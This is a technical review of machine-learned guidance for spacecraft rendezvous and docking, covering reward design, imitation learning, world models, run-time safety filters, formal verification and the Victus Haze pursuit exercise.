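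A chaser 100 m from the target could dock gently at 0.05 m/s, using about 1.2 m/s of delta-v. It could instead make one burn of 0.5 m/s and hit the target without braking, or do nothing. The table gives the score for each option, ignoring discounting and assuming that the chaser stays in the corridor.

| Fuel weight a | Contact-speed weight b | Gentle docking | Ramming | Doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
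| 20 | 10 | 175.5 | **185** | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | **166** | 90 | 0 |
| 250 | 200 | −110 | −25 | **0** |

With the first reward weights, the chaser scores best by ramming the target, because braking loses more points than a hard impact. The last weights penalize fuel use so heavily that the chaser scores best by never leaving.

The keep-out penalty can fail in the same way. Suppose that going round the zone takes an extra 0.5 m/s, which loses 10 points when a is 20, while cutting across it takes 8 seconds. If c is 1, the shortcut loses only 8 points and training will favour it, but if c is 50 it loses 400. The penalty discourages entering the zone without preventing it, so any finite weight may be too low in some situation that the engineers didn't consider.

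Banker and colleagues first trained simulated chasers by subtracting points for touching the target too fast. The chasers then struggled to reach the target at all, because most early attempts were fast and training associated the target with penalties. When a bonus for moving slowly near the target replaced the penalty, several versions docked in all five test attempts. The task was still very easy, since the chaser started 3 m away and could thrust only along one line. Because the bonus grows as the chaser slows down, a chaser could in theory collect it at every step by hovering just outside the docking tolerance, so the reward for docking has to be large enough to outweigh the accumulated bonus.

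Eddy and colleagues found that without a reward for closing the distance, their policies learned to stay in the area but never to approach, even after 20 million steps. Penalizing the chaser at every step for being far away can instead teach it to fail early, because ending the episode may be the quickest way to stop losing points. In *From Orbit Matching to Docking*, Storey-Matsutani, Zlotnik and colleagues (2026) avoided this by rewarding the change in distance or orbit from one step to the next.

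### From distant orbits to the docking port

A single policy has trouble covering a whole rendezvous, because the first burns may change the chaser's speed by hundreds of metres per second and the last ones by millimetres per second. Storey-Matsutani and colleagues therefore trained five policies, one each for orbit matching, three stages of approach, and docking. They also trained a sixth network, a manager, to choose which policy to run. The manager can return to an earlier stage if an approach goes wrong. When the separation exceeds 100 km, a fixed rule selects orbit matching instead of leaving the choice to the manager.

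In 1,000 simulated missions, the managed system reached the target 99.4 per cent of the time. Running the same five policies once each in a fixed order succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time. Both typically finished 0.98 m from the target, just inside the 1 m tolerance, at about 9 mm/s. This is reasonable evidence that the manager helps, but both systems used the same learned policies, so the comparison does not measure whether learned guidance is better than conventional guidance.

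Fuel use is also hard to judge. The median mission needed 5,707 m/s of delta-v with the manager and 5,685 m/s without it. With a typical chemical engine, about 85 per cent of the chaser's starting mass would have to be propellant. Most of that delta-v went on orbit matching, because the inclinations of the simulated orbits could differ by up to 45°, a change no real servicing mission would attempt. This makes any waste closer to the target hard to see in the totals. In separate tests, the policy for the first stage of approach used a median of 27 m/s to get from between 3 and 10 km away to within 1 km. A two-burn transfer of 6 km along the track would need about 13 m/s if it took 17 minutes, the average length of that stage in the full missions. This comparison is rough, because the chasers started in different directions from the target and some were already moving, but it suggests that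 the policy could use less fuel.

*Temporal Attention-Enhanced Mixture-of-Experts Guidance for Multi-Revolution Low-Thrust Rendezvous* addresses a more realistic low-thrust problem. One policy handles the long transfer using differences between the two orbits, another handles the final phase using relative position and velocity, and a third network blends their thrust commands. Trained together, the three networks succeeded in all 600 missions, with an average flight time of 6.9 days and 294 m/s of delta-v. Switching abruptly from one policy to the other at 4 km succeeded in 599 missions but needed an average of 13.9 days and 528 m/s.

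Part of that gain came from the extra joint training, which the abrupt version didn't get. Blending alone brought the averages down to 10.2 days and 439 m/s. The fixed switch may also have come too late. Results improved steadily as the researchers moved the switch out from 1 km to 4 km, the farthest they tried, whereas in one mission the jointly trained system gave the terminal policy most of the control from 124 km. The researchers counted an approach as successful if it came within 10 m at less than 1 m/s, which would be suitable for handing over to another system but is far too fast for docking.

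A neural network can also supply the initial trajectory for a conventional optimizer. Nonconvex optimizers improve this trajectory step by step, and a poor starting point can lead to a bad solution or none. The network generates the trajectory quickly, and the optimizer then enforces thrust limits and other constraints. This is safer than having the network control the spacecraft directly, because a bad guess mostly wastes time, provided that the software checks the final trajectory and has a fallback if the optimizer fails.

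The low-thrust researchers tested learned guidance as a starting point for an optimizer on one mission. The learned guidance took 7.1 days and used 302.6 m/s of delta-v, which the optimizer reduced to 252.4 m/s without changing the arrival time. A conventional guidance law took 13.3 days and used 575.8 m/s, which the optimizer reduced to 245.0 m/s, slightly less than from the learned path but over almost twice the time. Without the optimizer, the learned guidance performed much better than the conventional law, but one mission with two different arrival times can't show that it gives the optimizer a better start.

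### Copying an expert

Imitation learning avoids the reward problem. Engineers record a good controller flying many approaches, then train a network to give the same output in the same state. But the recordings cover only the states that controller reached. A small error takes the chaser slightly outside those states, where the network is less accurate, so the next error tends to be larger.

One remedy is to predict a whole sequence of actions at each step and average the overlapping predictions for the current moment. Shao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning-based spacecraft rendezvous and docking method with Expert Demonstration*, trained a network this way on 50 recorded approaches by a model predictive controller, starting about 100 m from the target. The network's final error, which adds position error in metres to speed error in metres per second, averaged 1.23 over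 five test runs. A basic imitation network that predicted one action at a time had an error of 39. A simple feedback controller had an error of 2.05, and the model predictive controller had an error of zero to the precision given.

Shao and colleagues also report that their network used 21 per cent less energy than the expert. That figure is doubtful because they calculated the expert's energy from its thrust commands but inferred the network's from the chaser's changing position and speed. The simple feedback controller used less than a third as much energy as the network. Two reinforcement-learning methods failed to converge, but both were developed for simpler problems, and Shao and colleagues had to extend them to control rotation. Such methods need a lot of tuning, so their failure is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't do the task.

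### Steering from images

Most guidance software receives a position estimate and doesn't process the images used to produce it. In *Action Chunking with Transformers for Image-Based Spacecraft Guidance and Control*, Posadas-Nava, Scorsoglio and colleagues (2025) trained a network that computes thrust and torque from camera images together with the chaser's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. The simulated chaser started about 25 m from a docking port on the space station.

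The network learned from 100 demonstrations, about 6,300 steps of flight, and missed the port by 0.99 m on average, compared with 1.39 m for a reinforcement-learning policy trained on 40 million steps. The network's commands were also smoother, changing 82 per cent less from one step to the next. But the method needed few examples only because the demonstrations came from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning. The network's worst misses were also larger, with one run in a hundred off by more than 2.2 m, compared with 1.8 m for the reinforcement-learning policy.

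Moving the starting point caused a bigger problem. In training, the chaser started within 1 m of the nominal point along each axis. When the researchers widened that range to 2.5 m, the chaser came within 2 m of the port in only 5 per cent of runs. Even the best run from a starting point within the training range missed by 18 cm, and docking with the station requires accuracy of 10 cm. With errors this large, image-to-command guidance is far from ready to replace a separate pose estimate, which engineers can at least check before acting on it.

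### Learning a model of the motion

A world model is a network that predicts the sensor readings after a given action, so a planner can use it for different goals, whereas a learned policy can only perform the task it was trained for. Eddy and colleagues trained a world model on 500,000 recorded steps around the space station, including camera images. Their planner starts with 128 possible sequences of thrusts, predicts the result of each over 64 steps, and scores them by how well they approach the port. It then averages the sequences, giving the best ones most of the weight. The spacecraft flies the first eight steps of the averaged sequence, and the planner plans again.

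The world model and a PPO policy that received position data but no images each made 50 attempts at each of eight ports, three of which were absent from the training data. The world model succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts and PPO in 29 per cent. At the three new ports, the figures were 40 and 17 per cent. An attempt counted as a success if the chaser came within 1 m of the port at some moment without touching the station, at any speed and facing in any direction.

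PPO overtakes the world model when speed, orientation and rotation also count. At the five familiar ports, PPO met all the conditions within 1 m in 36 per cent of attempts, and the world model did so in 13 per cent. Within the 10 cm needed for docking, the rates were 11 per cent for PPO and 3 per cent for the world model. Each system also hit the station in more than a third of its attempts at these ports. Eddy and colleagues attribute much of the world model's poor results to their limited tuning of its planner. This is plausible, since they had refined PPO's reward over many training runs.

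A much simpler controller seems to have done better than either. To produce training data, the researchers flew some approaches with a standard feedback controller, which pushes in proportion to the chaser's distance from the port and damps its speed. About half of those approaches met the full docking conditions, and the rest hit the station. The starting distances were somewhat different, but half is so far above 11 per cent that the researchers should have used this controller as a baseline.

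### Language models as operators

A language model can replace the person who types commands. It receives a text description of the situation, including the positions, velocities and remaining fuel, and outputs a command that other software carries out. In *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators* (2024), Rodriguez-Fernandez, Carrasco and colleagues connected a language model to Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight video game, and came second in a contest for software that manoeuvres near uncooperative satellites. The result is surprisingly good for a general text model, but the contest took place in a game and did not test flight sensors or flight computers.

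In a less direct arrangement, a planner controls the flight. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous*, the 2025 study of six manoeuvres described earlier, turns an instruction in ordinary language into a trajectory that has to satisfy the safety constraints. More than 90 per cent of its trajectories matched the instruction. This suits language models better than choosing thrusts because people can change a goal in words, a delay of several seconds does little harm at a hold point, and the planner can reject an impossible request. However, the planner can't detect a request that is safe but not what the operator meant.

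### Tests on real hardware

Simulators leave out some of the difficulties of real thrusters and sensors, so researchers also use robots that float on a thin film of air. The robots slide across a very flat table almost without friction, but they can move only in two dimensions and turn about one axis. Hovell and Ulrich tested their learned guidance at Carleton University in Canada, which has three of these robots. Their network chose the desired motion, and a conventional controller fired the thrusters to follow it.

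On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory installed the staged-training policy on an Astrobee robot, a cube about 30 cm wide that flies inside the space station using fans (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*). The network had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons and had to fit in less than a megabyte of memory. It received the robot's velocity, its rotation rate and its distance and angle from the goal, and returned a force and a torque. Astrobee's usual software still worked out where the robot was and drove the fans.

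In about seven minutes, the robot undocked, turned 20° each way, moved half a metre and tried twice to dock. The first attempt failed when the robot's position error passed a preset limit and the onboard software switched from the learned policy to the standard controller, which held the robot still. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot had misjudged its position but couldn't establish the cause. A person then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded while the communication link was down.

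The learned policy was less accurate than the standard controller in simulation, on the ground and in flight, although the researchers compared the flight with a simulation of the standard controller, not with a second flight. The test showed that a policy trained entirely in simulation can control a real robot in weightlessness, but it gave no reason to prefer that policy. A half-metre flight through air is also weak evidence of how the policy would perform in a rendezvous, where orbital motion bends every path and nothing slows a drifting chaser.

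On 30 October 2025, according to the University of Würzburg, a neural network trained there by reinforcement learning turned InnoCube, a small satellite in orbit, to a commanded orientation. InnoCube turned by changing the speed of its reaction wheels and did not approach another object. Chapin and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning did not appear to have flown on any real spacecraft, but this was out of date by the time their paper appeared that December.

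| Test | What the network controlled | What it did not control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carleton air-bearing craft | Desired motion across a table | Thruster firing |
| Astrobee on a NASA air-bearing table | Force and torque, sliding across the table | Position estimate, fan speeds |
| Astrobee inside the space station | Force and torque in every direction | Position estimate, choice of goal, fan speeds |
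| InnoCube in orbit | Orientation | Orbit |

None of these tests put a learned policy in charge of one satellite approaching another in orbit.

### Training against an evading target

An evading target can spoil an approach with a small burn. A burn of 0.1 m/s along its orbit changes its distance from the chaser by about 1.7 km over the next orbit. A chaser that detects the burn at once can match it with a 0.1 m/s burn of its own. If it detects the burn one orbit later, it needs about 2.5 m/s, or 25 times as much, to get back in position within a quarter of an orbit.

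A burn by the target may be hard to detect. If the chaser estimates range by making a burn and measuring how the target's direction changes, it can't separate the change caused by its own movement from the change caused by the target's. Range measurements from lidar or radar remove most of this ambiguity, but only within the sensor's reach.

To train a policy for approaching a manoeuvring target, researchers must simulate the target's behaviour. They can give the target a fixed escape routine or random burns, or train a second network to control it, with a reward that rises when the chaser's falls. The two networks then improve against each other. With any of these methods, the chaser may learn to beat only the particular opponent it trained against. For example, a policy trained against a target that always flees forwards may have no useful response to one that brakes. Training against many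 different opponents helps, but researchers cannot anticipate everything a real operator might try.

Allen and colleagues released a set of simulated games in 2023, including the pursuit contest that the language model entered. Gaudet, Furfaro and Linares had trained a policy in 2020 to intercept a manoeuvring target using only its direction. Interception is easier than rendezvous in one important respect, because the interceptor doesn't have to match the target's speed. Rendezvous studies mostly leave evasion out. Storey-Matsutani and colleagues, for example, assume that the target never fires a thruster. The evidence on evading targets therefore comes from games and simulations, and much of it concerns hitting the target or staying near it, not docking.

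### Where learning beats conventional planning

Short computing time is the clearest advantage of learned guidance. The networks of Storey-Matsutani and colleagues each have about 36,000 weights and compute an action in roughly 0.1 milliseconds on a laptop processor. A flight computer a thousand times slower would take only about a tenth of a second. Storey-Matsutani and colleagues cite conventional optimization times of 0.34 to 4.82 seconds for a rendezvous problem, though on different hardware. Training all six networks took about six and a half hours.

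Near the target, a conventional planner often only needs to update every few seconds, and recent convex solvers are fast enough for that. The speed of learned methods matters more for long or nonconvex problems, such as a low-thrust transfer lasting many orbits. Some learned methods also need so much computation that they lose this advantage. Eddy and colleagues' planner, for example, makes more than 8,000 predictions for each new plan, using a network with 6.4 million weights.

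Learned policies can tolerate conditions that were absent from their training. The low-thrust system in *Temporal Attention-Enhanced Mixture-of-Experts Guidance for Multi-Revolution Low-Thrust Rendezvous* completed all 600 missions despite position errors of 5 m and velocity errors of 2.5 cm/s on each axis, using only 2.4 per cent more delta-v. It also completed them all when the thruster stopped working in the Earth's shadow, although the average mission then lasted 11.2 days. These results show that the policy is robust, but not that it is more robust than a conventional method, because the researchers didn't put one through the same tests.

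When Shao and colleagues added random noise to the state measurements, the model predictive controller's average final error rose from zero to 285, while the network's barely changed. This may overstate the network's advantage, because a Kalman filter would normally smooth such readings before a controller used them. The simple feedback controller's error also barely changed, from 2.05 to 2.10, so resistance to noise doesn't require learning. In Stewart and colleagues' simulations, Astrobee's standard controller handled a change in the robot's mass about as well as the learned policies did, even though the policies had trained for it.

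The recent studies hardly test learned guidance on unmodelled targets. The case for learning ought to be strongest there, because a conventional planner needs a description of the target and a network might learn to manage without one. The targets in these studies are known, don't evade and mostly hold a fixed orientation. The image-based policy failed when its starting point changed slightly. The world model transferred to new docking ports, but the station's shape was already in its training data.

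The model may be more useful as an alarm. Eddy and colleagues tested it on approaches in which a second capsule, absent from all the training data, was docked at the station. Its predictions of the camera images became less certain as the capsule came into view, and a simple threshold on that uncertainty correctly identified whether the extra capsule was present in 98 per cent of 45 approaches. They seem to have set the threshold using 25 normal approaches that they also counted in the result, so the true rate is probably lower. Still, a warning that the scene doesn't match expectations would also help a conventional planner, and the chaser could respond by stopping at its next hold point.

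## Checking a learned controller's commands in flight

A chaser can stop at a hold point after an alarm only if other software can overrule the learned policy. This software, called run-time assurance or often a filter, sits between the policy and the thrusters. It checks each command, passes on the safe ones and alters the rest.

### Why tests are not enough

Even in a simple docking task, the chaser's position and velocity can take infinitely many values, and tests only sample them. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), Mandal, Amir and colleagues trained networks of several sizes to dock in two dimensions under a speed limit, then simulated 4,000 flights with each. A network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each obeyed the limit in 30 per cent of flights. The figure was 5 per cent with 32 neurons per layer, 100 per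 cent with 64, and 92 per cent with 200. Nearly all these networks docked every time, so docking success was a poor guide to whether a network would obey the speed limit.

After 4,000 simulated flights without a violation, a controller's failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure assumes that real flights start from the same mix of positions as the simulated ones. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) add in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that ground tests can't fully reproduce conditions in space, and that a mistake during a test in orbit could create debris.

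### Switching to a backup controller

A filter has to act while the chaser can still avoid a collision. A 12 kg chaser with a 1-newton thruster brakes at 0.083 m/s², so it needs 6 m to stop from 1 m/s. If it is 5 m from the target at that speed, braking can no longer prevent the collision. Engineers therefore exclude such states from the safe set, leaving only those from which at least one available command keeps the chaser in the set.

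The simplest filter switches between two controllers:

- If the policy's command would keep the chaser in the safe set, the filter passes it on.
- Otherwise, the filter sends the backup controller's command.

The filter can check whether the predicted state is in the safe set using a formula that engineers worked out before launch, or it can simulate the backup controller from that state to check whether the chaser stays safe. The formula is quicker to check, but it is hard to write one that isn't overcautious.

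The backup can be much simpler than the policy. It might only brake, or steer the chaser onto an unpowered ellipse around the target. Astrobee's software made a similar switch when it replaced the learned policy with the standard controller. But the backup usually makes poor progress with the task, and the policy has no control while the backup is running.

### Changing the command as little as possible

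The other design keeps the policy's command but adjusts it just enough to satisfy a safety condition. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe such a filter from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It starts from the equation of motion

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the chaser's whole state, including position and velocity, and u is the thrust. The function f gives the motion with the thrusters off, and g gives the effect of thrust. Engineers then write a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when the chaser is within a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The thrust must satisfy

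L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes with the thrusters off, and the second is the change that thrust adds. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so the margin can shrink quickly when the chaser is far from the limit, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it reaches the limit. Of the thrusts that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command.

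Suppose the speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance, so at 100 m it is 0.4 m/s. For a chaser flying straight at the target, the barrier function is

h = 0.2 + 0.002d − v

where d is the distance and v is the closing speed. If a is the acceleration towards the target and α(h) is 0.1h, the condition becomes

a ≤ 0.1h − 0.002v

At 100 m and 0.35 m/s, h is 0.05. The policy commands the full 1 N, which would take the 12 kg chaser to 0.43 m/s within a second. The condition allows an acceleration of only 0.0043 m/s², so the filter cuts the thrust to about 0.05 N. If the chaser is already moving at 0.4 m/s, it has to brake with about 0.01 N, because the limit falls as the chaser approaches the target. A chaser flying exactly at the limit would cover the 100 m in just under six minutes. This example ignores orbital accelerations, which are about 0.0003 m/s² or less along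 this path. A real filter includes them in the first term.

The controller in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) keeps the contact speed within a set range, since a rule against any contact would prevent docking. In a simulation with random disturbances, the chaser docked at 0.11 m/s after 1,153 seconds.

Hobbs and colleagues list eleven constraints for proximity operations, including separation, speed, passive safety, temperature, battery charge and keeping sensors pointed away from the Sun. The filter can enforce many of them together, and a switch handles those that don't fit the barrier form, such as a limit on total fuel use.

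Hobbs and colleagues report that most of their run-time filters for inspection took well under 2 milliseconds on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors. Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, argue that run-time filters need more computation than small satellites can spare. The measurements are better evidence than this general objection, although they don't cover the slower radiation-hardened processors.

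Arora and colleagues build the constraints into training and fly the network without a filter. An earlier method of this kind taught simulated chasers to hover just outside the docking area, where they violated few constraints but never completed the task. The researchers added a separate reward signal for meeting the docking conditions, which raised the completion rate to 79.4 per cent. The new policy complied with the constraints 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for a policy trained without them. The remaining violations are the kind that a filter is meant to stop.

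### Training with and without the filter

If the filter is on during training, it may correct dangerous commands so reliably that the policy never learns to avoid them. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) by training 880 policies, most of them for docking in two or three dimensions. The chaser started at rest, 100 to 150 m away, and counted as docked if it came within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s, which is much easier than real docking.

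The table gives results for two-dimensional docking with policies trained with PPO and a formula-based switching filter. Each row averages the results of ten policies, each flown 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps in violation, filter off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
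| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |

Policies trained with the filter but not penalized for triggering it still docked well after the researchers removed the filter, but they broke the speed limits for two-thirds of the flight. Penalizing each intervention during training nearly eliminated the violations, though flights took about three times as long.

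Policies depended more obviously on the filter when it simulated its backup controller. In two dimensions, the success rate of policies trained without a penalty fell from 92 per cent with the filter on to 34 per cent with it off. With a penalty, the rate still fell from 73 to 46 per cent. In three dimensions, policies trained with the penalty did about equally well either way, at 89 and 92 per cent. The penalty therefore helps but doesn't reliably prevent dependence. The degree of dependence also varied with the random numbers used in training.

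A policy that depends on the filter leaves the chaser with one layer of protection instead of two, even if the filter is always on in flight. If the filter had a fault, all the policy's bad behavior would go uncorrected. A policy that rarely needs correcting also reduces the filter's computing time, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

The evidence on fuel use is weaker. Hobbs and colleagues report "significant improvements in fuel usage" for inspection policies trained with a filter and a method that lets operators change the mission's priorities. They don't quantify the improvement, and the comparison doesn't separate the filter's effect from that of the training method.

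For a more realistic test, the laboratory flew drones that imitated satellites by following simulated orbital paths. The inspection policy and filter stayed within their limits despite disturbances. The test provides useful evidence about noise and timing, but not about real thrusters or sensors in orbit.

### Proving that a network is safe

Formal verification checks a network before flight. A program takes the network and a property, such as "the chaser never exceeds the speed limit", and tries to prove that the property holds for every state in a region or to find a counterexample.

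Proofs about a whole flight are difficult because each command changes the state that the network receives next. Mandal and colleagues avoid following the flight step by step by training a second network, called a certificate, which assigns a number V to each state. The verifier has to prove three things:

- V is no more than a value β at every starting state.
- V is higher than β at every unsafe state.
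- Whenever V is at or below β and the chaser hasn't arrived, V falls by at least a fixed amount at the next step.

Together these conditions guarantee that the chaser arrives without entering an unsafe state. The chaser must eventually arrive because V can't fall forever, and it can't reach an unsafe state because V would have to rise.

The verified controllers had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and about 560 adjustable numbers, compared with about 36,000 for each policy in Storey-Matsutani and colleagues' rendezvous system. Mandal and colleagues could cover starting positions only up to 3 m from the target along each axis with a single certificate within a 12-hour limit. A chain of five controllers and certificates extended this to 11 m and took about 5.7 hours. The proof covers both arrival and the speed limit, but only in two dimensions, and it assumes the state is known exactly.

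Other proofs cover larger distances but establish less. *POLAR-Express* (2023) checked the speed limit for 120 control steps, from starting positions between 24 and 26 m along each axis and a single starting velocity. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) covered positions up to 25 m along each axis and proved that either the distance or the speed must fall within 12 steps, which isn't enough to prove that the chaser arrives.

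The researchers' original network, with 256 neurons in each layer, failed this check. In one counterexample, the chaser started about 0.7 m from the target, moved steadily away and turned back only after many steps. To get a proof, the researchers shrank the network, changed its reward and trained it from starting points within 5 m instead of 150 m.

When verification fails, blocking the last dangerous command may be too late, as it would be for the chaser that needs 6 m to stop. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) therefore search backwards for an earlier command to change. Their controller divides the possible states into cells and gives one fixed command for each, so they can alter a few cells without changing the rest. The method repaired controllers in three simulated tasks, including two-dimensional docking. A controller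 can fail verification and still be safe, because the verifier allows for more motion than the chaser can make.

Larger networks remain a problem. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) presents conditions whose size doesn't grow with the number of layers. These conditions show that different paths converge and that disturbances have limited effects, but they don't show that the paths avoid a collision. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) removes the network from the flight software. During design, a language model proposes numbers for a conventional controller and its certificate, and a separate program checks the certificate. This seems a more practical way to get a guarantee for tasks that a conventional controller can handle.

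### What the filter cannot catch

Eddy and colleagues point out that barrier-function guarantees are limited by the models behind them. Navigation is the first weak point. A filter using DART's faulty navigation data would have failed just as DART's collision avoidance did. DART's estimated distance at impact was 130 m, which gives a speed limit of 0.46 m/s in the example. The filter would not have intervened, because DART appeared to be retreating.

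Engineers can add a margin for navigation errors. If the distance may be wrong by 10 m and the speed by 0.05 m/s, the filter should keep h above 0.07 m/s. But this works only if the navigation is already accurate. A margin for the 2 m/s velocity error that DART's requirements allowed would leave no permitted speed within 900 m of the target.

The filter also needs a correct model of thrust. A weak thruster may do little harm, because the filter keeps measuring the result and commanding more thrust. In the example, a thruster giving half the commanded force would let the chaser exceed the limit by about 8 mm/s. A reversed sign in the software, like the one that made ASTRO turn away from the Sun, would be much worse, because every command to brake would speed the chaser up. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that allow for unmodelled disturbances, but the filters' guarantees hold only up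 to a maximum disturbance that engineers choose beforehand.

In the laboratory's prototype, operators can change the limits, rank them or turn them off during a mission. They may need to do this when two limits conflict, but a mistaken setting can weaken or remove a safeguard even when the software works correctly.

None of the eleven constraints covers the target's identity. The filter calculates distance and speed relative to whatever object the navigation system is tracking, so a chaser can approach the wrong satellite slowly and safely without triggering the filter. Preventing this requires a separate check, such as comparing the object's orbit and shape with those of the intended target before the approach begins.

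## Which decisions are made onboard today

People still choose which satellite a chaser approaches. An approach involves at least seven further decisions: whether to start, which burns to make, how to keep track of the target, how to react if it manoeuvres, whether to abort, when to make contact and when to leave. Operators can assign each decision to the onboard computer or keep it on the ground, so two flights that both count as autonomous may make very different sets of decisions onboard.

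The table compares three recent flights and one servicing mission that has launched but not yet reached a client. Jackal pursued a satellite called Puma in Victus Haze, a US Space Force exercise. In Remora, software from Starfish Space flew one of Impulse Space's Mira spacecraft towards an older one. The following year, Impulse Space brought the same craft even closer to a third Mira. The Mission Robotic Vehicle has two robotic arms for working on satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up. "Not disclosed" means the operators have not specified in their announcements who or what makes the decision.

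| Decision | Jackal's pursuit, July 2026 | Remora, 2025 | Impulse's close approach, July 2026 | Mission Robotic Vehicle, from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the target | Space Force | The two companies | Impulse Space | The operator and its clients |
| Permission to start | Space Force, then the company's ground team | Starfish staff, about 20 km out | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
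| Calculating burns | Ground team and its software | Onboard software | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tracking the target | Onboard software | Onboard software | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Reacting to the target's manoeuvres | Ground team | Target had no propellant | No evasion reported | No evasion expected |
| Aborting | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
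| Making contact | No contact | No contact | No contact | Not disclosed |
| Departing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The most serious gap in the table is the abort row, because an abort often leaves a person the least time to decide. Astroscale has disclosed more about ADRAS-J, whose software twice broke off an approach by itself. The spacecraft in the table may well have similar protection, but their operators have not described it.

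### Who authorised the Victus Haze approaches

Victus Haze is an exercise in examining an unfamiliar satellite soon after it appears. In Space Systems Command's *US Space Force demonstrates responsive launch for VICTUS HAZE mission* (2026), Colonel Bryon McClain described its purpose as responding to "irresponsible behavior on orbit". True Anomaly, a Colorado company founded in 2022, built and operates the Jackal spacecraft, which launched on 3 May 2026. Rocket Lab built and operates the Puma spacecraft, and launched it from New Zealand on 19 June.

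The first permission came six months before that launch. New Zealand law requires the Minister for Space to approve every payload launched from the country. The minister approved Puma on 17 December 2025, according to *Permitting Decision Summary VICTUS HAZE Puma*, a notice from MBIE, the ministry that handles the permits. The minister had to be satisfied that Rocket Lab would operate Puma safely, that the operation was consistent with New Zealand's international obligations, and that there was an adequate plan to limit debris. Even then, the minister could have refused in the national interest.

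The Space Force gave the later permissions. Its Space Safari office put Rocket Lab on alert and then ordered the launch, which took place 16 hours and 42 minutes later. It also assigns each sortie, or separate flight task. Breaking Defense's *Space tag* (2026) reports that the Space Force sets objectives and boundaries but doesn't prescribe what happens within them, and that neither company knows exactly how the other's spacecraft will behave. The two spacecraft were to swap the roles of chaser and target over about six months. Brian Rogers of Rocket Lab contrasted this with earlier missions, in which the target was usually a dead satellite or an object the chaser had released.

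In Jackal's first sortie, Puma did not try to escape. Jackal circled it several times, photographed it and returned to its original orbit within 61 hours, under a 72-hour limit. Drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, Сизов (2026) adds in *Приватні пілоти виконують орбітальні місії для Космічних сил США* that Jackal found Puma with its own sensors from 2,000 km away and that how close they came is classified. It is less clear how Jackal knew where to look. True Anomaly's chief executive, Even Rogers, told Breaking Defense that the team used "some awkward cueing", which may be a mishearing of "off-board cueing", or directions from sensors elsewhere.

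True Anomaly's *First VICTUS HAZE Mission Complete* says a program called Mosaic planned the sortie, commanded the manoeuvres and ran the imaging. The company's next announcement calls Mosaic a "ground system", so at least the planning probably took place on Earth rather than onboard Jackal. Rogers said the team had criteria for what Jackal had to achieve before it left. True Anomaly hasn't explained whether people or software judged that Jackal had met them.

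Rocket Lab (2026) reports that Puma pursued and photographed a target satellite in under 59 hours, against a limit of 84, but does not say what Puma did by itself. These times are little help in judging onboard autonomy because they cover the whole operation, including any time people spent planning, checking and waiting for a radio link.

### How Jackal followed an evading target

The second sortie is a better test, because Puma was trying to get away. According to True Anomaly's *VICTUS HAZE Mission Update* (2026), it went as follows:

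1. Space Systems Command assigned the task on 14 July.
2. The team on the ground had a validated plan in under 30 minutes.
3. Jackal flew the approach in a burn sequence lasting 23 minutes.
4. Puma fired its thrusters to get out of view.
5. Jackal sent its observations to the ground.
6. The team made and checked a new plan, then sent it up to Jackal.
7. Jackal carried out the new burns, closed in again and photographed Puma.

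This account comes from True Anomaly. Payload's *True Anomaly Chases an Evading Target* adds that Jackal came within about 10 km of Puma, inside the 10 to 20 km range the team had been told to aim for, and then circled it, which gave Jackal two chances to take pictures. Those details also come from the company, in an interview with its chief operating officer, Sarah Walter.

Jackal's main onboard task was tracking. In open-loop tracking, a spacecraft points its camera at the target's predicted position. In closed-loop tracking, it corrects its aim using what the camera detects, so it can keep following a target that has left its predicted orbit. Jackal switched between the two and used its own measurements to estimate Puma's new orbit. Payload's *True Anomaly Declares Mission X-3 Success* reports that Jackal had already practised tracking moving targets while manoeuvring itself, in a test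 flight that True Anomaly paid for.

People decided how to respond to the new orbit. Walter compared the operators to a racing driver and Mosaic to the car, and called the operators "the brains, the judgments, and the mission-setters". Rogers calls Jackal an "Autonomous Orbital Vehicle", but True Anomaly describes it as following Puma autonomously in this pursuit, not deciding how to chase it.

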